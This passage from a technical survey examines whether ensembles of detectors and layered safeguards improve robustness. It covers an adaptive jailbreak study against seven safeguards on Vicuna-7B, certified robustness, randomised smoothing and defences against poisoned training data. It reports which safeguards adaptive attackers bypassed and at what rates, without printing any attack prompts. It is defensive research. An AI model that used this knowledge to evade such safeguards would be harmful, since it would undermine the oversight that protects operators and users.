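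The second theorem still holds here and gives a bound of 59%. A φ measured before the attack would have given a misleadingly low bound. An operator therefore needs error rates and correlations measured under the attack the ensemble will face, but an adaptive attacker chooses that attack after seeing the ensemble.

Hsu and colleagues argue that attacking many different models at once takes a lot of computation, and that an input which fools all of them may not exist. They do not claim that any single measure of diversity protects against every adaptive attack. Their tests with decision trees also suggest that switching models can still help when the attacker targets several trees. These tests leave open whether the same is true of text detectors.

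### Gains on fixed attack sets

Most reported improvements from combining detectors come from static attacks. *Unity is strength* (Craighero, Angaroni and colleagues, 2021) combines three detectors of manipulated images. Each detector uses the hidden layers of an image classifier to score how unusual an input looks, and a logistic regression weights the scores. Across two networks, three image collections and four standard attacks, the combination ranked first in 22 of 24 settings, including one tie. The gains were largest on the attacks that were hardest to detect. On one of these, AUROC rose from 89.0% for the best single detector to 92.2% for the combination.

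In those tests, the regression learned its weights from examples of the same attack it was tested on. Craighero and colleagues also trained it on one attack and tested it on the other three. The combination then had the highest AUROC in only 7 of 18 settings. In the worst setting, its AUROC was 60%, while its best member's was 98%. Another member had detected the training attack almost perfectly, but its AUROC in that setting was 31%, which is worse than guessing.

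The attacks in this second test were new to the detectors but were not designed to evade them. Craighero and colleagues expect that such different detectors would be hard to fool at the same time, but they leave adaptive attacks to future work.

In a more recent example, Neves, Cruz Filho and colleagues (2026) built a filter for language models, *GuardNet*, that averages the outputs of three small text classifiers. It detects jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's safety training, and prompt injections, which hide instructions in the text that a model processes. On 50 prompts of their own, the ensemble had an F1 score of 0.92 and its best listed member 0.87. F1 is the harmonic mean of the detection rate and the share of flags that are correct. Neves and colleagues acknowledge that some known attacks leaked into that test set. The scores also use whichever threshold worked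 best on the same 50 prompts. At a threshold of 0.5, the ensemble scored 0.77.

On 200 prompts that the classifiers had not seen, the ensemble had an F1 score of 0.714, compared with 0.667 for the strongest member with a reported score. Half of the prompts were harmless, so a detector that flagged everything would also score 0.667. The ensemble flagged 85% of the harmful prompts and 53% of the harmless ones. Its AUROC of 0.747, against 0.650 for the same member, is better evidence of a gain, but does not show how many harmful prompts the ensemble would catch at a false-alarm rate of 1%. The paper reports no adaptive attack.

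Ensembles have done much worse in tests against adaptive attackers. He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, found that an ensemble of three separately designed image detectors was barely harder for an adaptive attacker to defeat than its strongest member.

### Seven safeguards against an adaptive attacker

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, measured shared failures among safeguards for a language model. They protected Vicuna-7B, an open model from 2023, with seven safeguards:

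- a likelihood filter, which flags text that the model finds improbable;
- a filter that looks for anomalies in the tokens, the small pieces of text that the model reads;
- two probes, simple classifiers that read the model's internal activations, one at an early layer and one at a middle layer;
- a guard model, a separate language model that classifies prompts and responses;
- a system prompt that encourages the model to refuse harmful requests;
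- an aggregator, which runs the model on several slightly altered copies of a prompt and takes a vote.

Alotaibi and Ahmed set the thresholds of the two filters and two probes so that each blocked 1% of a collection of ordinary instructions. The attacker knew which safeguard was in place and tried to obtain harmful answers to 100 requests. An attempt counted as a breach if an automated grader judged the answer harmful. They ran the whole attack three times, which gives 300 attempts per safeguard.

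Without any safeguard, 74% of attempts succeeded. The guard model reduced this to 3% and the aggregator to 65%. With any of the other five safeguards, the rate stayed between 72% and 75%.

Some of these safeguards did far worse against adaptive attacks than against static ones. The middle-layer probe flagged 89 of the 100 harmful requests in their original wording, but none of the 300 prompts from the adaptive attack. The likelihood filter flagged every prompt from one static attack and none from the adaptive one.

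#### Three ways to measure shared failure

Whether two safeguards "fail together" can mean three different things, and Alotaibi and Ahmed measured each separately.

The attacker targets each of the two safeguards separately, with prompts written for that safeguard. The test measures whether the same harmful requests succeed against both.

**The same inputs.** Both safeguards receive an identical prompt. If they are breached with probabilities p₁ and p₂, both fail on a share

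$$p_1p_2+\varphi\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

of the prompts. Only this second measurement gives the φ used in the earlier formulas.

**The assembled system.** The attacker targets all the safeguards at once, as they would run in service.

Attacking each safeguard separately doesn't show how hard the whole system is to beat. Two safeguards may both fail on the same request, but on different prompts, each of which the other safeguard would catch. An attack on the whole system has to find one prompt that gets past every safeguard, which could be much harder than beating each one separately. One safeguard can also change another's input, for example by rewriting the prompt.

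#### A baseline without safeguards

An attacker can get some requests answered more easily than others, and this alone makes any two safeguards fail on the same requests. To measure this effect, Alotaibi and Ahmed correlated the results of their three attacks on the unprotected model. The correlation (φ) averaged 0.620, ranging from 0.564 to 0.658. The φ between two safeguards is evidence that they share a weakness of their own only if it is clearly above this baseline.

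Among the 15 pairs that did not include the guard model, φ ranged from 0.488 to 0.646. Five pairs were above the baseline, but by at most 0.026, which is small compared with the typical 95% interval for a pair, 0.343 wide. Controlling for how often each request succeeded against the unprotected model reduced the average φ of these pairs from 0.585 to 0.171.

The safeguards are therefore far from independent, but most of the association comes from differences between requests. Eckhardt and Lee's model predicts this if requests that are easy for the attacker correspond to its difficult inputs. The six pairs that included the guard model had a φ between 0.014 and 0.110. These low values are not strong evidence of useful diversity, because the guard model blocked almost everything and left few breaches to correlate.

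The test on identical inputs shows another way to misread φ. Alotaibi and Ahmed collected 800 prompts from the attacks on the seven safeguards and on the unprotected model, and ran all of them through every safeguard. The likelihood filter and the early-layer probe both let all 800 through, which gave them a φ of exactly 1, a value that would normally suggest an identical blind spot. The token filter blocked seven prompts and the middle-layer probe blocked 30. Without the results for the unprotected model, these four safeguards would have seemed to fail for a common reason, when they were nearly inactive.

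#### Attacking the assembled system

The table compares the assembled combinations with two figures. The prediction is the share of requests on which the attacker breached every member when attacking each one separately. The last column gives the breach rate of the best member alone.

| Combination | Measured | Predicted | Best member |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven safeguards | 2% | 2% | 3% |
| Six, without the guard model | 57% | 47% | 65% |
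| Likelihood filter and token filter | 72% | 65% | 72% |
| Both probes | 75% | 67% | 73% |
| Middle-layer probe and system prompt | 76% | 67% | 73% |
| Token filter and aggregator | 66% | 59% | 65% |

If the six safeguards in the second row had been independent, their breach rates would have multiplied to 14%. The prediction of 47% already accounts for shared failures on the same requests, yet the attacker still did 10 percentage points better. In the four pairs, the attacker did 7 to 9 points better than predicted.

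Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute these gaps to interactions between members, but chance in the attack could account for much of them. The prediction for a pair counts a request only if two separate attacks both succeed, whereas a single successful attack breaches the assembled pair. If two attacks on the unprotected model each succeed on 74% of requests, with a φ of 0.62 between them, the formula for joint failure implies that both succeed on 67%. The same method would therefore predict a breach rate of 67% for a system with no safeguards, 7 points below the true rate. With six members, six attacks have to succeed, so the prediction could be further off.

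The comparison with the best member avoids this problem because it uses one attack on each side. None of the four pairs did better than its best member. But three of the pairs combine safeguards that did not noticeably slow this attacker on their own, so their results are weak evidence about pairs of effective safeguards.

The six-member combination beat the aggregator, its best member, by 7 points. The size of this gain is uncertain because the 95% intervals overlap (51–62% for the combination and 59–70% for the aggregator).

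#### The cost in false refusals

The combinations also refused many more harmless requests. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested them on 100 harmless requests written as counterparts to the harmful ones. The unprotected model refused 8. For 60 of the requests, at least one of the seven members refused, but the assembled system refused 83.

The assembled system refused 23 requests that no member refused on its own. The "any" rule cannot produce such refusals when members only inspect an input. But the system prompt and the aggregator change what the model reads or generates, so the safeguards work on different material in the assembled system than they did alone. The seven-member system also refused 398 of the 400 harmless prompts in a second collection.

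The gain of the six-member combination is much less attractive because it refused 82 of the 100 harmless requests, while the aggregator alone refused 20. The full system reduced breaches from the guard model's 3% to 2%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance, but raised false refusals from 26 to 83. Neither result shows an improvement over the best member at a fixed false-alarm rate.

#### A second attack and a second model

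Alotaibi and Ahmed then repeated the measurement with an attack that searches differently. This attack tried a median of 24 candidate prompts per request, compared with 720 for the first attack, and usually did worse. Its success rate against the unprotected model was 22%, while the first attack's was 74%.

The second attack succeeded against the guard model 19% of the time, compared with 3% for the first. The second attack alone breached the guard model on 55 attempts, and the first alone on 6. The second attack made far fewer attempts overall, so a larger search cannot explain its higher success rate.

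The best member also changed, from the guard model under the first attack to the system prompt under the second. The system prompt let through 7% of attempts in the second attack, although it had given no protection against the first. An operator who had measured only the first attack would have kept the guard model and discarded the system prompt. This supports combining safeguards even when one looks far better than the rest, but Alotaibi and Ahmed do not report an attack of the second kind on a combination.

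The result for pairs also held under the second attack. The baseline φ was 0.296, and only one of the 15 pairs without the guard model exceeded it, by 0.030. The three estimates behind that baseline ranged from 0.178 to 0.402, so an excess of that size is little evidence of a real difference.

Llama-2-7b-chat, another open model from 2023, refuses harmful requests more readily. The first attack succeeded in 15% of attempts against the unprotected model. None of 300 attempts succeeded against the seven-member system, but it also refused all 500 harmless prompts. The six-member combination let through 6.3% of attempts, slightly more than the 5.3% its best member let through.

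Correlations on this model were too unstable to compare. The first two runs without safeguards gave a baseline φ of 0.504, and no pair exceeded it. A third run lowered the average baseline to 0.304, and eight pairs then exceeded it. So few attacks succeeded that a handful of requests can change φ considerably. The method is therefore least informative about safeguards that almost never fail, which are the ones an operator would most want to use.

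#### How far the results reach

Both protected models are small and date from 2023, and all the harmful requests come from one collection. The attacks used single prompts, not conversations. Newer models with other safeguards could behave differently.

The results also depend on one grading pipeline. The grader sometimes refused to judge a response, and a second model judged those instead. One of the two researchers labelled 618 responses by hand, most of them difficult for the grader to judge, without seeing the automated verdicts. The researcher counted 494 as breaches and the automated graders 402, so the attacks may have succeeded more often than the reported rates suggest. Using the human labels where they existed lowered the baseline φ from 0.620 to 0.594, and no pair that excluded the guard model exceeded this new baseline. The main conclusion about pairs therefore still holds, although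 the same person designed the study and labelled the responses.

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) examines whether rule-based checks and language-model checks on an AI agent's actions fail independently. It describes the seven-safeguard study as the closest earlier measurement. Its own correlations come from tests without an adaptive attacker, so they cannot confirm or contradict what Alotaibi and Ahmed found under attack.

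## Certificates of robustness for ensembles

A defence that holds up against one attack may do much worse against another, as the guard model in Alotaibi and Ahmed's tests did. A certificate rules out a whole set of attacks by proving, for one input, that no change within a stated limit alters the classifier's output. The limit is usually a distance. A classifier has a certified radius of r at an input if it is proven that no perturbation smaller than r changes its output there. PAC-Bayesian bounds instead limit the average error over random inputs.

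A certificate proves that a classifier's output is stable, but the output can still be wrong. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly and that have a certificate at the chosen radius.

The radius also depends on how one measures distance. For images, two common measures are the straight-line distance between two lists of pixel values and the largest change to any single pixel. Rewording a harmful request is not a small change in either sense. All the experiments below use images, so their figures do not apply to text filters, although the arithmetic of votes does.

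### Counting certified members

Suppose five detectors all flag a harmful image, with certified radii of 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.1 and 0. An attacker who changes the image by less than 0.3 cannot alter the first three answers. Three flags are a majority, so the majority vote has a certified radius of at least 0.3.

In general, if more than half of the members are certified to give the correct answer near an input, so is the majority vote. If an ensemble flags an input when at least k members do, a harmful input stays flagged within the k-th largest certified radius among the members that flag it. Under the "any" rule (k = 1), this is the largest radius, 0.5 in the example. A harmless input that all members pass is certified under the "any" rule only within the smallest of their radii, because one flag is enough to cause a false alarm.

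Counting the members' certificates does not require the members to err independently, because each certificate covers every perturbation within its radius, including those an attacker designs with full knowledge of the ensemble.

*Certifying Joint Adversarial Robustness for Model Ensembles* (Jonas and Evans, 2020) also studies a unanimity rule, which accepts an answer only if all members give it and otherwise rejects the input. If one certified member gives the correct answer, the ensemble cannot accept a wrong one. The attacker may still be able to force a rejection, so this guarantee is weaker than a certificate that the output stays the same.

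### Checking the members together

Counting certificates can miss protection that comes from members failing in different places. In the earlier example of three fragile classifiers on a line, none has a certificate, yet their majority vote is right everywhere. A joint check can prove this because it tests whether one perturbation can fool enough members at once.

Jonas and Evans check the members jointly by averaging their output scores. The average is itself a neural network, so a method for certifying single networks can certify it too. The result also covers the unanimity rule. If the correct class has a higher average score than every wrong class at every permitted perturbation, then for each perturbation and each wrong class, at least one member scores the correct class higher. The members therefore never all agree on a wrong answer. The member that scores the correct class higher can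 change from one perturbation to the next, which is why checking members one at a time proves less.

Jonas and Evans present the joint check as the less strict of the two, but each can succeed where the other fails. If one member has a certificate and another is wrong with a very high score, the average may be wrong, although the first member still protects the unanimity rule. A team using the unanimity rule can run both checks and accept a certificate from either.

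The experiments used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and allowed attacks to change each pixel by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The single network was trained to resist attacks on all digits, while each ensemble member specialised in resisting attacks on some of them. The table gives the best ensemble of each size.

| Networks | Certified, unanimity | Certified, average |
|---|---|---|
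| One | 72.7% (single network) | 72.7% (single network) |
| Two | 77.3% | 78.1% |
| Five | 84.1% | 85.3% |
| Ten | 85.4% | 85.6% |

The unanimity figures appear to come from checking members one at a time. Checking them jointly adds only 0.2 to 1.2 percentage points, so most of the 13-point gain over the single network comes from the specialised training.

However, specialisation is bad for majority voting. The member trained to protect the digits 0 and 5 had certificates for only 16.7% of the test images. Three of the five members almost never had certificates for the same image, so the majority rule certified almost no images.

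With ten members, the unanimity rule also rejected 9.7% of unaltered images, though it reduced the error on unaltered images to 0.1%, from 5.0% for the single network. Averaging the ten members rejected no images and gave an error of 1.5%.

The single network is a weak baseline. *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers* (Mangal, Wang and colleagues, 2022) lists single networks with certified accuracies of about 95% on the same data and under the same limit on the attacker. An operator would do better with one of those networks than with all ten specialists.

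Jonas and Evans also tried an exact method, which searches for the smallest perturbation that fools a network. Out of 100 images, the average of two very small networks was certified on more than either network alone at every distance they tested. The search was too slow for larger networks, so the results in the table come from a faster method that overestimates what an attacker can do. This method does not certify vulnerable inputs, though it can miss some robust ones.

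### When a combined certificate is false

A cascade is another way of combining certified classifiers. It tries its members in a fixed order and returns the answer of the first one that has a certificate at the input. If no member has one, it returns the last member's answer without a certificate. Its certified accuracy looks good because the cascade counts an input as certified when any one member has a certificate there.

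Mangal and colleagues proved that the cascade's certificate can be false even when every member's certificates are true. Take a cascade of two detectors and a harmful input x:

1. At x, the first detector has no certificate. The second has one for "harmful", so the cascade returns "harmful" and claims that this answer is stable.
2. At a nearby input x′, the first detector does have a certificate, for "harmless". The cascade now returns "harmless".

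The second detector's certificate was correct, and the detector still outputs "harmful" at x′. But the cascade no longer uses that output. The certificate covered only the detector's output, not the cascade's choice of which detector to use.

Mangal and colleagues built an attack that exploits this and ran it on cascades that other researchers had published. One MNIST cascade had a claimed certified accuracy of 96.3%. The attack found a successful perturbation for 88.7% of the images counted in that figure, leaving 11.2% of the test set correct under attack. The best single network in the same cascade had a valid certified accuracy of 95.5%.

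The drop was smaller on CIFAR-10, where one cascade's claimed certified accuracy was 56.7% and its accuracy under attack was 50.1%. Mangal and colleagues write that cascades almost always ended up below their best member's certified accuracy, but their tables show this in only seven of 15 settings. In the other eight, the cascade may or may not be better than its best member, because accuracy under one attack is only an upper limit on the accuracy that can be certified.

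#### A sound voting rule

They also give a voting rule whose certificates are always true if its members' are. Let C(y) be the number of members that have a certificate for the winning class y, and let U be the number without a certificate, whatever they answer. The ensemble has a certificate if, for every other class j,

$$C(y)>U+C(j).$$

In the worst case, an attacker turns every uncertified vote into a vote for j. The certified votes cannot change, so y still wins. With two classes, the rule holds exactly when more than half of the members have a certificate for y. With more classes, fewer certificates for y are sometimes enough. For example, if all seven members have certificates, three for y and two for each of two other classes, y wins with three votes.

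Mangal and colleagues describe a case in which voting clearly helps. Three members each have correct certificates on 50 of 100 inputs, and exactly two members have one on each of the first 75, so the vote has a certified accuracy of 75%. This is the highest accuracy any arrangement can give, and the lowest is 25%, by the same arithmetic as for the right answers of three voters.

In practice, the voting ensembles did not reach the good case. Mangal and colleagues trained three networks of the same design from different random starts, in eight settings. In all eight, the equally weighted vote had a lower certified accuracy than the best single network. The difference was small on MNIST but reached 9 percentage points on CIFAR-10 (37.1% against 46.1%). They attribute the lack of improvement to too much overlap between the members. The networks from the published cascades overlapped too little,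 because each had trained only on images that the earlier ones could not certify. Learned weights usually gave almost the whole vote to the first of those networks.

### Why different gradients enlarge the radius

For linear detectors, one can calculate exactly how much averaging increases the certified radius. Suppose that each member flags an input when a weighted sum of its features is positive. Its margin at a harmful input is the value of that sum, and its gradient, the direction in which the sum rises fastest, is the list of weights. The shortest perturbation that reaches the decision boundary goes straight against the gradient, so

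$$\text{radius}=\frac{\text{margin}}{\text{length of the gradient}}.$$

Let N members all have margin m and gradients of length 1, and let every pair of gradients have cosine c, which is 1 for parallel gradients and 0 for perpendicular ones. Averaging leaves the margin at m. The squared length of the average gradient consists of N terms equal to 1 and N(N−1) terms equal to c, all divided by N², which gives (1+(N−1)c)/N. The radius is therefore

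$$m\sqrt{\frac{N}{1+(N-1)c}}.$$

The fraction under the root is the effective number of members with c in place of φ, and the radius grows by a factor equal to the square root of that number.

| Members averaged | c = 0 | c = 0.2 | c = 0.5 | c = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.41 | 1.29 | 1.15 | 1.05 |
| 3 | 1.73 | 1.46 | 1.22 | 1.07 |
| 10 | 3.16 | 1.89 | 1.35 | 1.10 |
| No limit | no limit | 2.24 | 1.41 | 1.12 |

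Two members with perpendicular gradients increase the radius by 41%, but two whose gradients have a cosine of 0.8 increase it by only 5%. Adding more members with the same pairwise cosine cannot raise the total increase above 12%.

Counting can also underestimate the radius of a majority vote, as it does for three perpendicular members with a margin of 1. Each has a certified radius of 1, so counting proves a radius of 1 for their vote. To fool two of them at once, an attacker has to move a distance of 1 in each of two perpendicular directions, so the vote's true radius is √2, or about 1.41. The average has a radius of 1.73.

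Equal margins matter as much as different gradients. If two members with perpendicular gradients have margins of 1 and 0.2, their plain average has a radius of 0.85, less than the first member's 1. The second margin must exceed 0.41 for the average to beat the first member. Weighting each member by its margin would give a radius of 1.02, but margins vary between inputs, so no fixed set of weights is best for all of them.

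*On the Certified Robustness for Ensemble Models and Beyond* (2022), by Zhuolin Yang and colleagues, is also about diverse gradients and large margins. According to Mangal and colleagues, its method averages the members' scores and certifies the average by randomised smoothing.

#### From linear detectors to networks

A neural network is not linear, but a certification method can place a linear function below its margin everywhere within the permitted region. Zhang, Cheng and Hsieh (2019), in *Enhancing Certifiable Robustness via a Deep Model Ensemble*, use such bounds. If member t has the bound cₜ + Lₜ·δ for every perturbation δ of size at most ε, then an average with weights αₜ has a margin of at least

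$$\sum_t\alpha_t c_t-\varepsilon\,\Bigl\|\sum_t\alpha_t L_t\Bigr\|.$$

The first part is the average margin, and the second is the most an attacker can take away from it. The members' sensitivities Lₜ partly cancel when they point in different directions, as the gradients did in the linear case.

The right way to measure the length of L depends on what the attacker may do. If the attacker may change every pixel by up to ε, the length is the sum of the absolute values of L's entries, and perpendicular gradients may not help. For example, if one detector uses only the first pixel and another only the second, their gradients are perpendicular, but the attacker can change both pixels by the full ε, so averaging the detectors doesn't improve robustness. Against this attack, averaging helps only if some members react to the same pixel in opposite directions.

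Zhang, Cheng and Hsieh trained five networks of the same design, each on a random 80% of the pixels. On CIFAR-10, averaging the networks with equal weights gave a certified accuracy of 46.4%, compared with 45.3% for the best member. On MNIST, equal weights gave 56.1%, below the best member's 57.0%, but weights chosen to increase the certified margins gave 57.2%. They also compared a weighted ensemble of small, varied networks with a published single network about seven times its size. On CIFAR-10 with larger perturbations, the ensemble's certified accuracy was 25.7% and the single network's was 21.8%.

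#### Counting directions is not a certificate

Adam and Speciel (2020), in *Evaluating Ensemble Robustness Against Adversarial Attacks*, use the same geometry to rate an ensemble without certifying it. They calculate the share of all directions that would lower every member's confidence in the correct class. If the members are nearly linear and the angle between two gradients is θ, measured in radians, this share is

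$$\frac{\pi-\theta}{2\pi}.$$

It is 50% for a single network or two identical ones, 40% for two networks whose gradients have a cosine of 0.8, and 25% for two networks with perpendicular gradients. For N networks with perpendicular gradients, it is 1/2^N.

If only a small share of directions lowers every member's confidence, an attacker who tries directions at random is slowed down, but one who knows the gradients can calculate a direction that works. When the members' gradients are perpendicular, moving against their sum lowers every member's confidence at once, however many members there are. Adam and Speciel also point out that the rating is perfect for a useless ensemble in which each member always returns a different class.

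They expect independently trained networks to have roughly perpendicular gradients. This is hard to reconcile with their paper's premise that attacks on one network often fool another. In the linear case, an attack on one member does not reduce the margin of another whose gradient is perpendicular. An engineer should therefore measure the angles between gradients instead of assuming they are perpendicular.

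### Randomised smoothing

Methods that follow a perturbation through every layer of a network become slow or imprecise for large networks. Randomised smoothing avoids this by treating the network as a black box and adding random noise to its input. For one input, it works as follows:

1. Make a small batch of copies of the input and add normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel. Classify the copies and note the most common class.
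2. Make a much larger batch of new noisy copies and count how often the network returns that class.
3. From this count, calculate a lower limit p for the true probability of that class under noise, at a high confidence such as 99.9%.
4. If p is above 1/2, return the class with the certified radius σF⁻¹(p), where F⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, as before. Otherwise abstain.

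The radius formula follows from the Neyman–Pearson lemma. Moving the input a distance r shifts the distribution of its noisy copies by r, which can lower the probability that a copy lands in the region where the network returns the certified class. By the lemma, among all regions with initial probability p, the one that loses the most probability is everything on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to the move. Its probability falls from p to F(F⁻¹(p) − r/σ), which stays above 1/2 as long as r is less than σF⁻¹(p).

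With σ = 0.25, the radius is 0.21 if the network returns the same class on 80% of noisy copies, and 0.58 if it does so on 99%. Making more copies gives a more precise estimate of the probability of that class but does not raise it. A much larger radius requires a network that is more consistent under noise.

#### Why averaging makes the output more consistent

Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2021), in *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers*, obtain that consistency from an ensemble. They average the scores of k networks and apply smoothing to the average as if it were one network. On a noisy copy, the margin of the correct class is its value on the clean input plus a random disturbance. If the disturbances of any two networks have correlation ζ, averaging multiplies their variance by

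$$\frac{1+\zeta(k-1)}{k},$$

which is one divided by the effective number of members, with ζ in place of φ.

If the disturbances are normally distributed and there are two classes, F⁻¹(p) is the clean margin divided by the standard deviation of the disturbance. Averaging k networks with equal margins then multiplies the certified radius by √(k/(1+ζ(k−1))), the same factor as for linear detectors. For example, if each network classifies 80% of noisy copies correctly at σ = 0.25, averaging ten of them with ζ = 0.5 raises the accuracy to 87% and the radius from 0.21 to 0.28.

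Averaging also makes wrong answers more stable. If the average margin favors the wrong class, reducing the variation gives that class a larger certified radius. Majority voting over repeated draws had the same weakness on hard inputs.

Horváth and colleagues tested ensembles of 3 to 10 networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The ensembles' average certified radius was 5% to 21% larger than that of their strongest member. The best ensembles reached average radii of 0.86 on CIFAR-10 and 1.11 on ImageNet, the highest reported at the time. Combining networks produced a gain even when they shared a design and training method and differed only in their random seeds. The ensembles needed more computation than any single member.

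Smoothing an ensemble of ten networks with 1,000 noisy copies of an input takes 10,000 network runs. Horváth and colleagues reduce the number of runs in two ways. If a fixed radius is enough, they sample in stages and stop early on easy inputs, which cuts the number of samples by a factor of up to 55. They also run the full ensemble only when the first few networks disagree. An operator who checks every request would still have to decide whether the certificate justifies many runs each time.

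### Certificates against poisoned training data

An attacker can also tamper with a detector's training data by adding harmful examples labelled as harmless. Voting can limit the damage if each training example is used to train only one member of the ensemble.

The defender splits the training data into N parts, using a fixed rule based only on each example's content, and trains one member on each part. If the rule depended on an example's position in the list, inserting one example would move others to new parts. With a content-based rule, adding or removing one example changes the training of one member, and therefore at most one vote.

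At a given input, let the winning class have v₁ votes and the runner-up v₂. The most harmful change takes a vote from the winner and gives it to the runner-up, which reduces the gap by 2. The output therefore cannot change if the attacker adds or removes r examples with

$$r<\frac{v_1-v_2}{2}.$$

Suppose that 50 members vote 38 to 12 to flag a request. The gap is 26 votes, so the request stays flagged after any 12 additions or removals of examples, but a thirteenth could produce a tie. Editing an example can move it to another part, which affects two members, so the request is guaranteed to stay flagged only through six edits.

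Detectors that need a fixed false-alarm rate may use a threshold other than a majority. If at least k members must flag a request and f of them do, it stays flagged after up to f − k changes. With k = 5, the request above stays flagged after up to 33 changes. However, an attacker could cause a false alarm on a harmless request with three flags by making only two changes.

This certificate does not assume that the members' errors are independent, but it does require that the members share nothing an attacker could have poisoned. If all 50 start from one language model that the attacker has corrupted, a single poisoned example may have affected every member. Training must also be repeatable, so that an unchanged part of the training data always produces the same member.

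Splitting the training data into more parts doesn't always help, because each member then trains on less data. If 100 members still voted 76 to 24, the guarantee would cover 25 changed training examples. If the smaller parts made the members weaker and the vote became 60 to 40, it would cover nine, fewer than the original 12. Even 12 examples are a small share of a large training set, about one in 8,000 if the set has 100,000. The guarantee doesn't cover changes to the input itself, which need a separate certificate.

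### A proof of error reduction, and its assumptions

The certificates so far concern particular inputs. Deng and Mu, in *Understanding and Improving Ensemble Adversarial Defense* (2023), prove a more general result, that an ensemble of two networks makes fewer errors than one. Their theorem covers fully connected networks trained to resist attack, and it applies whether the ensemble averages the two networks' outputs or takes the higher score for each class.

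Such training makes a network less sensitive to small input changes, so it has more trouble separating similar examples from different classes. Deng and Mu call two such examples an ambiguous pair. The theorem states that two networks together have a lower expected error on ambiguous pairs than one. It gives no radius and does not bound the error on any particular input. It also compares the ensemble with the average network from the same class of networks, not the best one.

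An engineer could check the main assumptions to different degrees:

- **Flatness.** The curvature of the loss must stay below a constant. One can measure the curvature at test inputs for chosen perturbations, but this does not prove that it stays low everywhere.
- **Bounded sensitivity.** A matrix calculated from the weights and activations must satisfy two size limits. One can compute it for a given network and input.
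- **Close pairs.** The distance between two ambiguous examples must be below a limit that depends on the two conditions above and on an adjustable number J, which is greater than 2. One can count the pairs that qualify, although there may be few.
- **Acceptable classifiers.** With a probability of at least 42.5%, a network must classify one example of the pair correctly, with a score of at least 0.5 + 1/J, and wrongly give the other example the same label with a lower score.

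The last assumption is the most restrictive. A smaller J allows pairs that are further apart but requires higher scores, 0.75 at J = 4 and 0.9 at J = 2.5. The condition also applies to both examples in each pair. Read literally, it requires the networks to classify each example correctly at least 42.5% of the time and incorrectly at least 42.5% of the time. The theorem therefore covers networks that are close to chance on ambiguous examples and excludes those that classify them well.

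It is also not obvious how to measure that probability. A trained network gives fixed answers to a pair, so the probability must come from drawing networks at random, and checking it for one pair would require training many networks. Averaging over pairs is easier, but the assumption applies to each pair separately. Deng and Mu did examine some of the assumptions in experiments on adversarially trained networks.

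The theorem covers ensembles of two fully connected networks, but the main experiments used ensembles of eight convolutional networks. A training method inspired by the theory raised the accuracy of one existing ensemble on CIFAR-10 from 35.5% to 40.4% under AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks. The main comparison includes only ensembles, so it supports the new training method but does not show that an ensemble beats a single network. The theorem also makes no distinction between averaging the networks' outputs and taking the highest score, but before the new training the same ensemble had an accuracy of 35.5% with averaging and 27.7% with the highest score.

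## Tests that would establish an improvement

Most teams will have to show by measurement that their ensemble beats the best detector they could run alone, because few will have a proof.

### Decisions to make in advance

Before anyone looks at the test data, the team should write down which single detector the ensemble has to beat, at what false-alarm rate and at what running cost. Each choice can change the winner. *Beyond ROC-AUC* (2026), which compares systems that verify people's identity from biometric data, reports as its main result that different systems did best on AUROC and at a strict threshold. A team that picks its measure after seeing the results can report a gain where a measure chosen in advance would have shown a loss.

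To show that the ensemble is the best use of a given budget, a test must compare it with the best single detector that budget can run, even if that detector is a larger model outside the ensemble.

The lower the false-alarm rate, the more harmless inputs the test needs. In *Measures, Uncertainties, and Significance Test in Operational ROC Analysis*, Wu, Martin and Kacker (2011) tested fingerprint matchers at a false-accept rate of 0.1%. They had about 120,000 comparisons between different people, enough for about 120 false accepts. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, 12,000 harmless inputs would give about 120 false alarms.

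### Choosing the best member

If a team uses the test set to choose the ensemble's best member, that member will look better than it is. Suppose five detectors each have a true detection rate of 80% and miss inputs independently. On 400 harmful inputs, each measured rate has a standard error of 2 percentage points, and the highest of the five will be 82.3% on average. An ensemble with a true detection rate of 81% would usually score lower than this member, although it is better than all five.

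Statisticians call this the winner's curse. *Valuing Winners* (2026) derives it from Jensen's inequality. The maximum is a convex function, so the expected maximum of several estimates is at least as high as the largest true value. Shared errors reduce the bias, because an easy test set raises all the scores together. With an error correlation φ of 0.4, the winner in the example would average 81.8%. The bias also shrinks as the test set grows. *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (2026) finds that the bias becomes negligible once one candidate is clearly ahead.

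The bias works against the ensemble here, but favours it when the team tries many combinations on the test set and reports the best. If 20 combinations all have a true detection rate of 80% and a φ of 0.8 with one another, the highest measured rate on 400 inputs will average 81.7%.

The team should therefore choose both the member and the ensemble on labelled data separate from the test set, and use the test set only once. If there is too little labelled data to split, the "zoom correction" from *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) gives valid confidence intervals for a winner chosen on the same data, whatever the dependence between candidates.

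A member chosen on separate data may not be the best one, so showing that the ensemble beats every member requires comparing it with each of them, as with the split-kl bounds.

### McNemar's test on the same harmful inputs

Now the team sets both thresholds for a 1% false-alarm rate, using separate harmless inputs, and runs both systems on the same 1,000 harmful inputs. Here is one possible result:

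| | Single detector catches | Single detector misses |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble catches | 765 | 60 |
| Ensemble misses | 35 | 140 |

The ensemble catches 82.5% and the single detector 80%. McNemar's test uses only the 95 inputs on which they differ. If the two were equally good, each of those inputs would be equally likely to favour either one, like a coin toss. The test statistic is

$$z=\frac{60-35}{\sqrt{60+35}}\approx 2.56.$$

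A split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 1% of the time (p = 0.010), so the result is significant at the usual 5% level. The 95% interval for the gain runs from 0.6 to 4.4 percentage points, and the operator has to judge whether a gain at the low end would justify running the extra classifiers. An unpaired test, which treats the two rates as coming from different inputs, would give p = 0.15 and miss the gain.

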